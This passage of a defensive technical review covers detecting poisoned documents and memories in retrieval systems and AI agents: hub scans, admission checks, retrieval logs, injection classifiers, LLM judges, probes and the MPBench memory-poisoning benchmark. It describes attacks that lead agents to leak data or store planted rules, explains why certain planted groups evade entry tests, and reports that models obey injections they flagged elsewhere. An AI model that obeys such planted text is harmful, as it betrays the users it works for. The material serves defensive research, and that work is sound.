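A periodic scan leaves a gap. A hub that arrives on Monday can influence answers until the next scan finds it. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, apply the count as an admission check, which tests a document before any query can retrieve it. For every test query, their software stores the similarity of the entry that currently ranks k-th. A new document would enter that query's top-k if its own similarity were higher. Its score is the share of test queries for which this would happen:

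h(d) = (1/M) × number of test queries qⱼ for which similarity(d, qⱼ) > τⱼ

M is the number of test queries, d is the new document, and τⱼ is the k-th best similarity for query qⱼ. If h(d) exceeds a threshold, the document goes into quarantine for review. Otherwise it enters the index.

The main test used 100,000 documents on finance and biomedicine, 5,571 test queries and k = 10. Pathak and Sharma set the threshold so that about 1 percent of a separate sample of ordinary documents would exceed it. It came out at 0.0007, or about four of the 5,571 queries. The check then flagged these shares of harmless documents:

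| Harmless documents | Tested | Flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents from the store | 2,000 | 24 | 1.2% |
| Definitions and overviews | 1,500 | 16 | 1.1% |
| Wikipedia passages on other subjects | 1,500 | 0 | 0% |
| Natural hubs | 1,000 | 862 | 86% |

One might expect overview pages to be natural hubs, since they touch on many subjects. In this store they behaved like any other page.

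At the main test setting, the check caught every planted hub that existed only as an embedding. An outsider usually has to submit actual text, and the check's recall on hubs made of text averaged 91 percent over five runs, with a low of 79 percent. Recall also depends on the embedding model, and with one of five models the check caught only 58 percent of the hubs aimed at a single topic.

Checking a new document against the test queries adds little time. On a laptop, converting a document into an embedding took 26.4 milliseconds and inserting it into the index took 2.0. The check took 0.18 milliseconds for scoring and 0.72 for updating the stored similarities, which together made up 3.1 percent of the 29.3-millisecond total. The scoring time doesn't grow with the number of stored documents, because the software compares a new document only with the test queries.

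Pathak and Sharma's other figures point to a less drastic conclusion than the one they draw from the 86 percent, which is that the count cannot be used to distinguish a natural hub from a planted one and that someone has to check the source. They defined natural hubs as the 1 percent of documents that queries retrieve most often, and set the threshold to flag about 1 percent of ordinary documents. A check that flags the top 1 percent by one count will inevitably flag most of the top 1 percent by a very similar count.

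Planted hubs typically score far higher than natural ones. The median natural hub would have entered the top ten for about six of the 5,571 test queries, and 99 percent of natural hubs would have done so for no more than about 16. A planted hub aimed at one topic averaged about 370. A threshold of 16 queries would flag about 1 percent of natural hubs, and the typical planted hub would still be far above it. The check would miss more of the weaker planted hubs, though Pathak and Sharma don't report how many more. Hubs made of text already sometimes escaped detection at the stricter setting.

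The check is also limited by its test queries. The rank correlation between its scores and a full count was 0.77 when half of the available questions were used as test queries, and 0.98 when all of them were. Pathak and Sharma keep a periodic scan to cover subjects that the test queries miss.

### Do scans within one topic help?

A hub aimed at medical questions might not stand out in a count across all subjects. The two studies differ on whether scanning one topic at a time solves this problem.

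Habler and colleagues built a store with 10 planted hubs, each aimed at one topic, and 15 harmless hubs that were retrieved for all kinds of queries. When they read the 10 highest-scoring entries, recall was 0 percent, because the harmless hubs filled the list. When they restricted the test queries to the target topic, recall rose to 100 percent.

Pathak and Sharma divided their store into 500 topics and compared a separate check for each topic with the single overall check. The topic checks caught no additional working hubs in the main comparison. The result was the same with five embedding models and with a second store of 100,000 general web documents. The topic checks did slightly worse on hubs made of text. With one model, they flagged 33 percent of harmless overview pages.

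Much of the disagreement comes from how each team used the count. Habler and colleagues ranked the entries and read a fixed number from the top, so 15 entries with higher counts could keep a planted one from being read. Pathak and Sharma compared each document with a threshold, so a harmless hub could not keep another document from being flagged. In Habler and colleagues' overall scan, the planted hubs had an AUC of 0.995, which in a store of 5,000 entries means that about 25 harmless entries ranked above the average planted one. A reviewer who read fifty entries instead of ten would probably have found most of the planted hubs without a topic scan.

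The very low threshold also helped. It flags any document that enters the top ten for about five or more of the 5,571 queries, so a hub that dominates even a modest topic will exceed it. But the same threshold also flags 86 percent of natural hubs. Raising it to avoid flagging them would make topic hubs easier to miss, and topic scans might then become useful.

Pathak and Sharma also explain this geometrically. In many embedding models, all texts lie within a narrow cone of directions, so a document that moves closer to one topic tends to move closer to the others too, and its overall count rises. The cosine similarity between the centre of one topic's queries and the centre of all queries averaged 0.47 to 0.96, depending on the model. They found an exception in a collection of COVID-19 research, which was isolated from the other subjects and had only 50 queries. A hub planted there could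 escape both kinds of check.

Some contrary evidence comes from image search, where Zhang and colleagues tested a correction that lowers the scores of entries retrieved for many typical queries. It reduced the share of queries for which an all-purpose planted image ranked first from 85.1 percent to 0, but images aimed at one cluster of related queries still ranked first for 95.3 percent of those queries. The correction adjusts rankings and doesn't flag entries, but it has the same weakness as an audit that uses typical queries, since too few of them concern the attacker's subject.

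Topic scans therefore seem most worthwhile for topics that are isolated from the rest of the store and where errors would be serious, and for audits in which reviewers read a short ranked list. Each topic needs enough test queries. If it has only five, an entry retrieved for three of them has a rate of 60 percent, which could easily be chance.

### Planted documents that are not hubs

Xian, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the positions of document embeddings, instead of retrieval counts, to find documents that come up only for a few chosen questions (*On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*). They planted text in three medical collections and tested 225 combinations of collection, embedding model, question set and type of planted content. The planted documents ranked in the top two results for 58 to 100 percent of their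 target questions.

One reason is that genuine documents lie far from the questions they answer, so a planted document that is closer to the question will outrank them. The angle between a medical question and the textbook passages it retrieved was about 70 degrees with a general-purpose embedding model and 41 to 53 degrees with a specialised biomedical one, where 90 degrees would mean no similarity.

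Xian and colleagues also measured a difference between the embeddings of poisoned and genuine documents. A poisoned document's embedding lies in a direction in which genuine documents hardly vary, although its length and its straight-line distance from them often look normal. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by dividing the distance in each direction by the usual variation in that direction. Suppose genuine documents typically vary by 10 units from east to west and by 1 unit from north to south. A document 5 units east of their centre has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.5, which is ordinary, while one 5 units north has a distance of 5, which is far outside the normal range.

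The calculation requires a set of clean documents about the questions that the owner wants to protect. The score of a new document x is

s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ is the average embedding of the clean set and Σ is the table of how its dimensions vary together. With hundreds of dimensions and a limited number of documents, Σ is unreliable, so Xian and colleagues blend it with a simpler table that assumes equal variation in every direction. They flag a document if its score exceeds that of 95 percent of the clean set. Detection was nearly perfect in almost all of their tests, and the method also filtered out more than 95 percent of the planted texts from PoisonedRAG.

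The threshold produces false positives, since 5 percent of the clean set exceeds it by definition. If a store of 200,000 entries varied in the same way, the method would flag about 10,000 harmless ones. It is better suited to a small group of high-stakes questions, such as drug doses, for which an owner can assemble a clean set and check new documents one by one. Someone also has to verify that the set is clean.

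### "Retrieved for everything, therefore planted"

An auditor must make several assumptions to infer from an entry's position at the top of a hub scan that somebody planted it.

The entry has to come up for nearly everything people ask, but a scan shows only that it comes up for the test queries. With 10,000 independent queries, a measured rate of 20 percent has a margin of error of less than 1 percentage point, so chance is a smaller concern than whether the queries resemble real questions. In Li and colleagues' tests, queries drawn from stored documents missed hubs that users' questions retrieved. The opposite error is just as possible, since an entry at the centre of a cluster of old reports may come up when other reports are used as queries but for hardly any employee's question.

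Frequent retrieval doesn't by itself show that an entry is malicious, because hubs also occur among random points and clean web passages. The degree of hubness is better evidence. Geometry alone could easily explain a factor of 1.9, but it is hard to explain that way why an entry ranks first for 21,136 of 25,000 queries when the strongest natural hub ranks first for only 102.

The proportion of flagged documents that are planted also depends on how rare planted hubs are. If a store of 100,000 documents contains ten planted hubs and the admission check catches all of them, a false-positive rate of 1.2 percent means that it also flags about 1,200 harmless documents. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged documents would then be planted. With the higher threshold of 16 queries, about ten natural hubs would still be flagged. If all ten planted hubs also exceeded that threshold, about half of the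 flagged documents would be planted.

Even harmless text can get an extreme score. A standard footer or disclaimer can become its own chunk and recur thousands of times, so Habler and colleagues lower the scores of large groups of near-identical entries. An owner may also have written a notice, such as a warning not to share customer data, so that it would come up for many questions.

A high count therefore justifies reading an entry, but not deleting it unread. In Cisco's announcement of the scanner, Chang, Habler and Narajala recommend scanning flagged documents for malicious content, and Pathak and Sharma propose checking where natural hubs came from. It also helps to read an entry alongside a sample of the queries that retrieved it. A page on expenses should come up for forty questions about expenses. If it also comes up for questions about parental leave and printer drivers, it is displacing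 better passages, and the owner has a reason to rewrite or remove it even if nobody planted it.

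## Retrieval frequency measured in real use

Test queries only approximate what people ask, whereas a retrieval log records the entries that the system fetches for each real question. A complete log would include both of the invented company's monthly questions about the supplier, which a random sample would probably miss. But a log can't cover questions that nobody has asked yet, and by the time an entry appears in it, the model has already read that entry at least once.

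### What a retrieval log must hold

The simplest format is one row for each entry that each question retrieves. With 10,000 questions a month and k = 5, that makes 50,000 rows, few enough for an ordinary spreadsheet. Each row needs these fields:

| Field | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| The question, or at least its topic | Count how many different questions an entry serves |
| Entry identifier and version | Tell a page from the same page after an edit |
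| Rank | Separate the top result from entries that barely made the top-k |
| Time of the retrieval | Notice sudden rises |
| Age of the entry's current version | Pick out new and newly edited text |
| Resulting answer or action | Check whether the entry had any effect, and on whom |

A document's age has to reset with every edit. Otherwise, a supplier's page would still look old and familiar after someone changed the account number on it.

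An agent may act on a note long after retrieving it, whereas a chatbot answers within seconds. *AgentTrace* (2026), a logging framework for agents, gives each event its own identifier and a second one shared by all events in the same run. An auditor can then connect an email to a memory that the agent read twenty steps earlier. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends logging every read, write, update and deletion, with the time, the trigger and the records involved. According to the survey, research papers rarely discuss such logs.

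The log should also show what the model received, which may differ from what the store holds. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, recorded memories as requests went out to the model, because the software around an agent may cut an entry short or insert text that never appears in the agent's own history. They counted identical copies as a single delivery while an earlier copy remained in the prompt. Without that rule, a note inserted before each of fifty steps would count as fifty retrievals.

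### Rates, rises and breadth

A log shows each entry's retrieval rate directly, such as 30 percent for the planted hub and 0.02 percent for the bank page. Unlike a rate from test queries, this rate doesn't depend on how well an auditor guessed what people would ask.

A sudden rise in an entry's retrievals may mean that a dormant entry has begun to take effect, or only that a routine deadline, such as the one for expense claims, is near. Thornton describes a test for such rises but did not evaluate it, since that would take data from a system in long use. The right threshold depends on the size of the store. Suppose that 5,000 pages average two retrievals a month each, and that retrievals arrive independently. In a typical month, about 23 of these pages will reach seven or more by chance. A threshold of twelve retrievals a month would produce a chance alarm only about once in twelve years.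 In practice, questions come in waves, so false alarms will be more frequent.

The third measurement is breadth, the number of different questions for which an entry is retrieved. Forty retrievals might come from forty unrelated questions or from one employee rephrasing the same question, so software has to group similar questions before counting them. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) tested planted texts in five artificial collections. Texts written for particular questions came up for 75 to 100 percent of those questions, 12 to 38 percent of other questions on the same topic, and none of 40 unrelated questions.

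*RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) describes an earlier filter that removes documents retrieved almost only for a small set of questions. The filter would probably also remove many genuine pages on narrow subjects.

Thornton's ratio, which compares how often an entry is retrieved for sensitive questions and for ordinary ones, is more selective. At a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent, it found 66.7 percent of the planted documents among Wikipedia articles but only 16.7 percent in a security forum's archive, where many genuine posts also answer sensitive questions. At that rate, one pass over each collection would raise about ten false alarms for Wikipedia and seven for the forum. Thornton prepared the questions in advance, so the ratio still needs to be tested on real use.

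Retrieval counts also overstate influence. Xu and colleagues followed individual memories through 8,000 recorded runs of a coding agent with three memory systems. Depending on the system, an average of 71.5 to 98.6 percent of the entries in each delivery to the agent were irrelevant to the task, and the agent acted on only 0.4 to 4.1 percent. A second model judged that, of the 714 entries the agent acted on, 421 helped, 16 did harm, and the rest made no difference or had an unclear effect. Nobody had deliberately planted text in these systems, so the 16 harmful entries don't indicate what an attack would achieve.

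The study also shows why the log should record the agent's actions as well as the final result. Five of the 16 runs with a harmful memory still ended in success. Of the entries the agent acted on, 51.8 percent were first acted on at a later step than the one where the agent received them, so a log that stopped at the next action would have missed them.

Automatically removing the most frequently retrieved documents can remove useful ones. Pathak (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Redundancy*, tested automatic removal on samples of 3,000 documents from a collection of COVID-19 research, with a stream of 50 repeating questions. The software gradually built a set of up to 40 test queries from the questions it observed, and removed any document that ranked in the top ten for six or more of them. A standard score for ranking quality fell by 45.4 percent. The roughly 3 percent of documents missing from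 the index at the end had supplied 62 percent of the relevant retrievals.

The remaining quality was almost the same with and without a planted hub, so most of the damage came from removing useful documents. With a threshold of four questions and the same rule for new arrivals, the software eventually emptied the index. The damage may be smaller elsewhere. In an earlier pool of 910 documents chosen to match the questions, a similar policy excluded only 0.22 percent of relevant retrievals. Automatic removal is still risky, and deleting an agent's most-retrieved memories is no better as a repair.

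### A limit on tests before retrieval

In June 2026, Pathak and Sharma proposed an admission check that examines documents one at a time, before they can be retrieved. Their August study, *Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026), examines what that check misses. Entries that look unremarkable individually can together dominate the results for a question. The study tested this with 100,000 documents and a small open model. The model repeated the planted claim for 88 percent of the targeted questions.

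An obvious response is to examine documents in groups. Pathak and Sharma derived a bound on how well that can work. It covers every test, however sophisticated, that sees only the embeddings of new documents and a set of test queries:

recall − false-positive rate ≤ TV(A, B)

A stands for groups of planted documents, and B for groups of the same size that honest users add. TV is the total variation distance between their distributions, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

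A test flags groups according to how they look. If planted and genuine groups look exactly alike, it will flag both equally often, so its recall can be no higher than its false-positive rate. If they differ, recall can exceed the false-positive rate by at most the size of that difference, measured as TV. With a TV of 0.05, for example, a test with a false-positive rate of 1 percent can find at most 6 percent of planted groups.

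The bound is a theorem, but how much it matters in practice depends on the size of TV, which Pathak and Sharma argue is close to zero. When someone adds several documents on a subject that few test queries cover, the documents' embeddings form a tight cluster in a sparsely covered region. This happens whether the person is an attacker or an engineer adding a new product manual. The two cases would differ in whether users ask about the subject, which nobody can observe before the documents become retrievable.

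They trained a classifier on thousands of examples, using every feature that such a test could compute. It separated planted groups perfectly from documents already typical of the store (AUC 1.00), but did no better than guessing when the genuine text came from the same region as the planted groups (AUC 0.46). When they set the false-positive rate to 1 percent on a mixture of both kinds of genuine text, the classifier caught 4.2 percent of the attacks.

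The second comparison was partly artificial, because Pathak and Sharma took embeddings of real documents and moved them into the region. If honest uploads seldom land there, a test at entry could do much better than 4.2 percent, but the paper doesn't report how often they do. The failure of one classifier also doesn't prove that TV is close to zero, since a better classifier might find a difference. Still, the evidence is strong enough that an owner shouldn't rely on a test at entry alone. The bound doesn't apply to tests that use other information, such as who supplied a document or which questions retrieve it.

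### Combining age with demand

Pathak and Sharma then built a detector that uses the log. For each question, it calculates what share of the top-k is new to the store, and it counts how many different questions retrieve that same cluster of new documents. It flags a cluster that is recent and has almost no demand beyond a single question. Neither condition would be enough by itself, as these invented cases show:

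| Results for a question | Added in the past 30 days | Different questions that retrieve them | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old manual for a rarely used machine | 0 of 5 | 1 | No |
| New parental-leave policy | 5 of 5 | 60 | No |
| Planted group | 5 of 5 | 1 | Yes |
| Manual for a machine delivered last week | 5 of 5 | 1 | Yes |

The last row is a false alarm. A reviewer could clear it quickly by asking whoever bought the machine.

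In the main test, Pathak and Sharma added groups of planted documents aimed at 300 questions, along with 300 genuine uploads on new topics. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the detector caught 100 percent of the attacks, while the best test at entry caught 4.2 percent. The detector also correctly passed 714 ordinary questions that had retrieved genuine new text.

The detector would probably do worse in real use than in these tests. Its record of demand came from benchmark questions, and a benchmark typically has several questions on each topic. A real company adds many documents that hardly anyone asks about in the first month, and each of them may look like the last row of the table. Even a 1 percent false alarm rate, if it applied to every question, would give the invented company about 100 false alarms a month. The signal is also weaker for popular subjects, because planted text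 about them comes up for many genuine questions too.

The detector needs recent questions, each document's arrival date, and a moving time window. It runs periodically over recent retrievals and doesn't slow down adding documents. But it cannot flag anything until at least one user has received the planted text, so the admission check is still worth having because it can stop broad hubs before they reach anyone.

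### Memories that a tool log misses

This assumes that the log contains every retrieval. Many agent owners log only tool calls, the operations that the model explicitly invokes, such as searching memory or sending an email. Those logs are sufficient for OpenClaw, which searches its memory through a tool, but they miss Hermes's persistent notes, which enter the context without a tool call.

Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, studied planted memories that made agents send information to an outside address. When an agent could get the address only through a memory tool, the log showed a retrieval before the harmful action in all 289 successful attacks. When the software inserted the memory silently, the log could show an email with no retrieval before it. In one comparison using GPT-4.1, a detector trained on sequences of tool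 calls flagged all 39 successful attacks that went through a memory tool, but none of the 57 in which the software had inserted the memory. A better detector would not help, because the log does not record the retrieval in those cases.

The remedy is to log each retrieval as a separate event, whichever part of the software performs it. This is easy to add because the code that inserts a memory has to fetch it first and can log its identifier then. According to Leong, OpenTelemetry, a common standard for recording what software does, already defines separate events for retrieval and memory operations, and ready-made tools add them to popular frameworks.

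Even a complete list of events shows only their order. In one of Leong's experiments, the agent looked up harmless facts before 12 of 40 successful attacks, while the attacker's address reached the agent by another route. An auditor who saw only "memory search, then email" would have blamed the wrong entries. This is another reason to record which entry and version each retrieval returned.

Better logging doesn't prevent false alarms either. Leong ran 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models, in which an agent had access to stored facts such as meeting times and deadlines and had to email its team. The detector flagged 24.7 percent of the sessions when looking up the facts was optional, and 57.6 percent when the instructions required it. It flagged every session in which the agent looked up a fact before sending an email, though a good assistant should do this when asked to remind the team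 of a deadline.

The rate also varied with the model and the search tool. GPT-4.1 triggered no false alarms when it had to look facts up by their exact names. When the tool searched by meaning, GPT-4.1 searched before emailing in 33 of 40 harmless sessions. A routine software change could therefore sharply increase the number of alarms.

If one session in a hundred is an attack, then at the lower false-positive rate and a recall of 98 percent, only 3.85 percent of the alarms would be real, with about 25 false alarms for every attack found. Leong tried to improve this by flagging only emails that followed a lookup and went outside the organisation, but that rule still flagged 58 of 129 legitimate emails to clients, suppliers and auditors.

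An earlier version of the paper recommended the signal as a first filter, followed by a check of the recipient. In the current version, Leong withdraws that recommendation and states that the signal is not a deployable detector. This kind of attack requires a lookup before an email, but so does ordinary work.

Leong's detector used the order and number of operations but not the age of the memories or the demand for them, so its failure isn't evidence against Pathak and Sharma's detector. Theirs may have a different problem with memory. They tested it on document collections, where many people's questions show which subjects are in demand. A personal assistant serves one person, and most of its new notes will be relevant to only one or two questions for weeks. Almost every legitimate note would then look like a recent entry with no demand.

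### The privacy of users' questions

People tell an assistant things they might not tell a colleague. An employee may ask how much sick leave they have left after a cancer diagnosis, or how to report a manager. A log of complete questions keeps these in one place, where an administrator, a court or a thief could read them. Employees who know about the log may also stop asking such questions.

Removing names from a query log offers limited protection. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names, and *New York Times* reporters identified one user from her searches. Storing embeddings of the queries instead of their text is also unsafe, because software can often reconstruct much of a short text from its embedding. The list of retrieved entries can also reveal what someone asked about. If a question retrieved the page on reporting harassment, a reader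 of the log can guess its subject.

Owners can reduce the risk by aggregating, which means keeping totals instead of individual questions. How far they can go depends on which measurements they want to keep:

| What the owner keeps | What auditors can still do | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with user identifiers | Everything above, and warn the people affected | What each person asked |
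| Questions without identifiers | Rates, rises, breadth and the demand-based detector | People recognisable from their wording |
| Weekly counts for each entry and topic | Rates, rises and a rough measure of breadth | Topics that concern only one or two people |
| Weekly counts for each entry | Rates and rises | Use of pages that few people need |

Protecting users' privacy can hide rarely retrieved pages from an audit. Reports often omit any total below a minimum such as five, because a count of one or two may point to a particular person. Such a report would leave out the planted bank page, which is retrieved twice a month. Adding random noise to the counts has the same drawback, since noise strong enough to conceal one person's question also conceals a page with two retrievals. Instead, the software could use the exact counts and show reviewers only the entries it flags, without the questions.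 Reviewers can judge most pages by reading them, and could be required to get a second person's approval before seeing who asked what.

The other option is to delete the questions soon. European data protection law obliges organisations to keep personal data no longer than its purpose requires. The demand-based detector uses a moving window of recent questions, so an owner could keep them for, say, 30 days and then reduce them to weekly counts. The drawback is that the owner won't know whom to warn if someone discovers harm later. If the finance department notices the false bank details after four months, the weekly counts will show only that the assistant used the page about eight times.

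For pages where an error would be costly, the owner can therefore keep a smaller record for longer. It would contain the entry's version, the date and a session identifier, but not the question asked. That would be enough to find the eight conversations and stop any payments that haven't gone out. For the page on reporting harassment, the same record would expose employees more than it would protect them, so the owner should set the retention period for each page separately.

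## Telling instructions from reference material

Auditors can examine an entry's wording as soon as it arrives, whereas a retrieval log can flag the entry only after somebody has received it. The most obvious thing to look for is text that gives instructions. Harmless documents also contain many instructions, so auditors need a definition that separates "tighten the screw" in a manual from a command to an AI system.

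### Grammar, addressee and authority

Instruction-like text directs its reader's actions. Grammar is the easiest sign to check. "Restart the database" is an imperative, and "must" and "shall" usually mark an obligation. But recipes, safety notices and meeting minutes also use these forms, and some instructions don't. "The user prefers short answers" is grammatically a statement, yet an assistant that finds it in its memory will shorten its answers.

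Who the text addresses matters more. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) describes an email that asks John to post an application and make a payment, then tells his email assistant to send bank statements to a stranger. It counts only the order to the assistant as an instruction. This rule excludes most office text, but it becomes unclear when an agent takes over a person's work, because if the assistant handles John's applications, the steps meant for him are now steps for the assistant.

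Text also carries a claim to some authority, such as the user's wishes, company policy or the developer's rules. An auditor can see the claim in the text but has to look elsewhere to find out whether the author was entitled to make it.

Five invented entries show how these signs combine:

| Entry | Grammar | Addressee | Authority it claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server runbook: "Restart the database, then clear the cache" | Order | The engineer on duty, or an agent doing that job | Operations team |
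| Security article that quotes an injection | Order inside a quotation | A model, but only within the quotation | None |
| Project file for coding agents: "Run the tests before every commit" | Order | The model | Project owner |
| Saved preference: "The user wants replies in French" | Statement | The model, by implication | The user |
| False policy: "Staff confirm their passwords on this outside site" | Statement | Staff | IT department |

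The project file is the clearest instruction in the table, and it is legitimate because developers write such files for coding agents to follow. The false policy is the only harmful entry, and it looks like reference material.

A runbook, a step-by-step procedure for operating servers, is harmless as long as every step is right, but changing one step can make it harmful without changing its style. An article that quotes a prompt injection is only mentioning it, but a model may still obey it. Chunking makes this worse, because a chunk may contain the quoted injection without the paragraph that explains it.

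Audits can therefore define an instruction as text that directs the model's behaviour, whatever its grammar, either by addressing the model or by setting out steps the model is expected to carry out. This definition covers the runbook, the project file and the preference. It covers the article only if a model might treat the quotation as addressed to it. The false policy is still a borderline case because it changes the model's behaviour by giving it a false account of what is normal.

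### Pattern lists and trained classifiers

The simplest detector searches for fixed phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Corll (2026), in *The Mirror Design Pattern*, tested 75 handwritten patterns on 524 texts, of which 248 were attacks. Precision was 99.2 percent but recall was only 14.1 percent, because people can word an order in more ways than a list can cover. Precision would also be lower in a real store, where attacks make up a much smaller share of the text. A list is still worth running because it takes almost no compute and shows the reviewer which phrase triggered the alert.

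Memory logs are harder to search this way because users' genuine preferences contain the same words as attacks. According to Dash and colleagues, attacks on agents' memories typically use verbs such as "remember", phrases such as "from now on", and statements about what the user prefers.

Another approach is to train a classifier on labelled examples. PIGuard, which Li and Liu (2024) introduced as *InjecGuard*, is a small language model that reads up to 512 tokens and returns a score. Its training set had 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections.

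Such classifiers easily learn shortcuts. Li and Liu found that a popular one flagged a harmless question about ignoring a warning in some code, apparently because of the word "ignore". They built a test called NotInject from 339 harmless sentences, each with one to three words common in attacks. The popular classifier flagged 43 percent of them, and Meta's first Prompt Guard flagged 99 percent.

Li and Liu looked for PIGuard's shortcuts by giving it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any that it flagged revealed a bias. They then generated 1,000 harmless texts containing those tokens and retrained the model from scratch. Its false alarm rate on NotInject fell from about 36 to 13 percent.

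*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that a newer guard model raised no false alarms on NotInject. That result is hard to interpret without the model's recall, the share of attacks it catches, because a detector can avoid false alarms by flagging very little. In Li and Liu's tests, Llama Guard 3, which Meta built to recognise harmful content, flagged fewer than 1 percent of the NotInject sentences but caught only 28 percent of the attacks.

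Results also vary greatly with the kind of text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen detectors at thresholds that flagged 1 percent of the harmless text in each test. PIGuard caught 95.1 percent of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but 2.1 percent of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark of the tool outputs that agents receive. PIGuard's training data had included 1,116 texts from BIPIA. A Horizon-Labs detector trained on the kind of text agents read did best on AgentDojo, catching 82.2 percent of the attacks.

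Liu's study includes 7,504 harmless passages from software documentation, business emails and educational web pages. These may be the most relevant part of the study for a store, since at 80 to 220 words they are about as long as typical chunks. At default settings, PIGuard flagged 9.4 percent of them and the larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.1 percent. At those rates, a store of 200,000 similar chunks would produce about 18,800 false alarms with PIGuard and 200 with Prompt Guard 2.

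### Marking the words that give orders

CommandSans marks the individual words that instruct an AI system, whereas a classifier that flags a whole page leaves the reviewer to find the sentence responsible. Das and colleagues had GPT-4 label instructions to AI systems in 4,000 texts, leaving instructions to people unmarked, and trained a small model to reproduce the labels. Software normally deletes the marked words before the agent reads the text. On AgentDojo, this cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 34.67 to 5.80 percent. An auditor could instead highlight the marked words and leave the entry intact.

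Das and colleagues also invited experts to attack an email agent protected by CommandSans. One of the 360 submissions succeeded by stating rules instead of giving orders. The researchers acknowledge that any method that looks for instructions has this limitation. The same limitation applies to the false password policy.

*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter filter that receives the user's task along with the text and removes instructions unrelated to that task. Wang, Chen and colleagues decided against deleting every imperative sentence because that would leave nothing useful in some harmless texts, such as an AgentDojo email that contains a to-do list for the week. A scan of a store has no user's task to give the filter, so an auditor would have to substitute a description of what the document is for.

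### A language model as judge

PromptArmor, a research method that shares its name with the security vendor behind FrontierBreach, uses a general-purpose language model to detect injected prompts. The software asks the model whether a text contains one. If the model answers yes, it copies out the injected part. The software then finds that part in the original text, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes it.

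*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1, used as the judge on AgentDojo, flagged 0.56 percent of the clean text and missed 0.13 percent of the injections. The older GPT-3.5 missed 60 percent of the injections. Adding a definition of prompt injection to the question reduced that to 16 percent, but the model then flagged 11 percent of the clean text. A model with 0.6 billion parameters was useless as a judge because it flagged 63 percent of the clean text when it answered directly and missed 76 percent of the injections when it reasoned first.

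Liu asked two small models to judge whether a text was trying to make an assistant do something the user had not requested. One model caught more than 60 percent of the attacks hidden in code, but only 1 percent of those that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. The wording of Liu's question may explain this gap, but Liu did not test other wordings. Even so, auditors looking for false policies should ask the judge about them explicitly.

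The trade-off persists in newer models. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), which tested how well models detect injections in web pages, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 wrongly flagged 19 to 28 percent of harmless pages. Opus 5.5 flagged only 4 to 5 percent, but its combined score for precision and recall was slightly lower.

### Text that influences its own judge

A model that judges suspect text has to read it, and the text may be written to influence the verdict. Corll therefore argues against using instruction-following models in the first layer of screening, since each one gives an attacker another component to steer. Das and colleagues deliberately chose a model too weak to follow instructions.

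Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a judging model may itself be open to injection, but found that it can still detect injections. Attacks succeeded 55 percent of the time against unprotected agents running on GPT-4.1, but the same model missed only 0.13 percent of injections when used as a judge. They also ran software that improved its attacks by trial and error against agents that PromptArmor protected. The judge missed 2.26 percent of the resulting injections, and 0.34 percent of the attacks succeeded. This is encouraging, although one automated search is weak evidence of how well the judge would resist a patient human attacker.

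A model that recognises an injection in one setting may obey it in another. In 74 percent of the cases in *BrowseSafe++* where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged it when its only task was to look for attacks. It therefore makes sense to give a judge no other task and no tools, to accept only a verdict in a fixed format, and to treat a missing or malformed verdict as a reason for human review. Running the judge alongside a classifier that can't follow instructions gives some protection if the text sways the judge.

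### Reading a model's internal states

In *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a model the text and examine the intermediate values it computes, rather than prompting it to judge the text. Their theory is that an instruction puts a model into a different state than a description does.

The software feeds the text to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and records a middle layer's hidden state at the last token, which is a long list of numbers. It then pairs the text with the reply "Sure." and calculates gradients, which show how the model's internal settings would need to change to make that reply more likely. "Sure." is a more natural reply to a request than to an encyclopaedia article, so the gradients should differ. A small classifier trained on 200 texts combines both measurements.

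Accuracy was 99.60 percent on texts like those in the training set and 96.90 percent on news articles with different inserted instructions. Half of the test texts contained instructions. If false positives and false negatives were equally common, the false-positive rate on the news articles was 3.1 percent. At that rate, a store of 200,000 texts would produce 6,200 false alarms.

All the harmless texts came from Wikipedia and news outlets, which rarely give instructions. The method may therefore have learned only to recognise instructions, in which case it would also flag a runbook. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) supports this concern with tests of probes, simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states, in six open models. Standard probes flagged 92 to 98 percent of harmless texts formatted like injections. Adding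 such texts to the training data reduced the rate to between 3 and 16 percent. False alarms stayed low in new applications, but the number of attacks the probes caught depended on the model and the threshold.

### MPBench

MPBench, a benchmark by Dash and colleagues, tests whether planted text gets into an agent's memory and affects its later responses. In each case, a user gives the agent an ordinary task, such as summarising a document, and the material for the task contains planted text. After the session, a language model checks whether the agent's memory contains the entry the attacker intended. If it does, a new session begins with a question on a related subject, and a language model checks whether the planted entry affects the agent's response.

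The benchmark has 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones, spread over seven settings such as email, web browsing and calendars. Dash and colleagues ran the attacks on OpenClaw and Hermes. The "later used" columns are percentages of the entries that the agent had stored:

| Planted text | Cases | OpenClaw: stored (%) | OpenClaw: later used (%) | Hermes: stored (%) | Hermes: later used (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
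| Direct order to remember something | 600 | 18.25 | 44.23 | 42.67 | 86.33 |
| Order that depends on the user's reply | 600 | 67.89 | 13.79 | 76.00 | 92.76 |
| Repeated claim | 600 | 45.10 | 11.31 | 85.17 | 69.86 |
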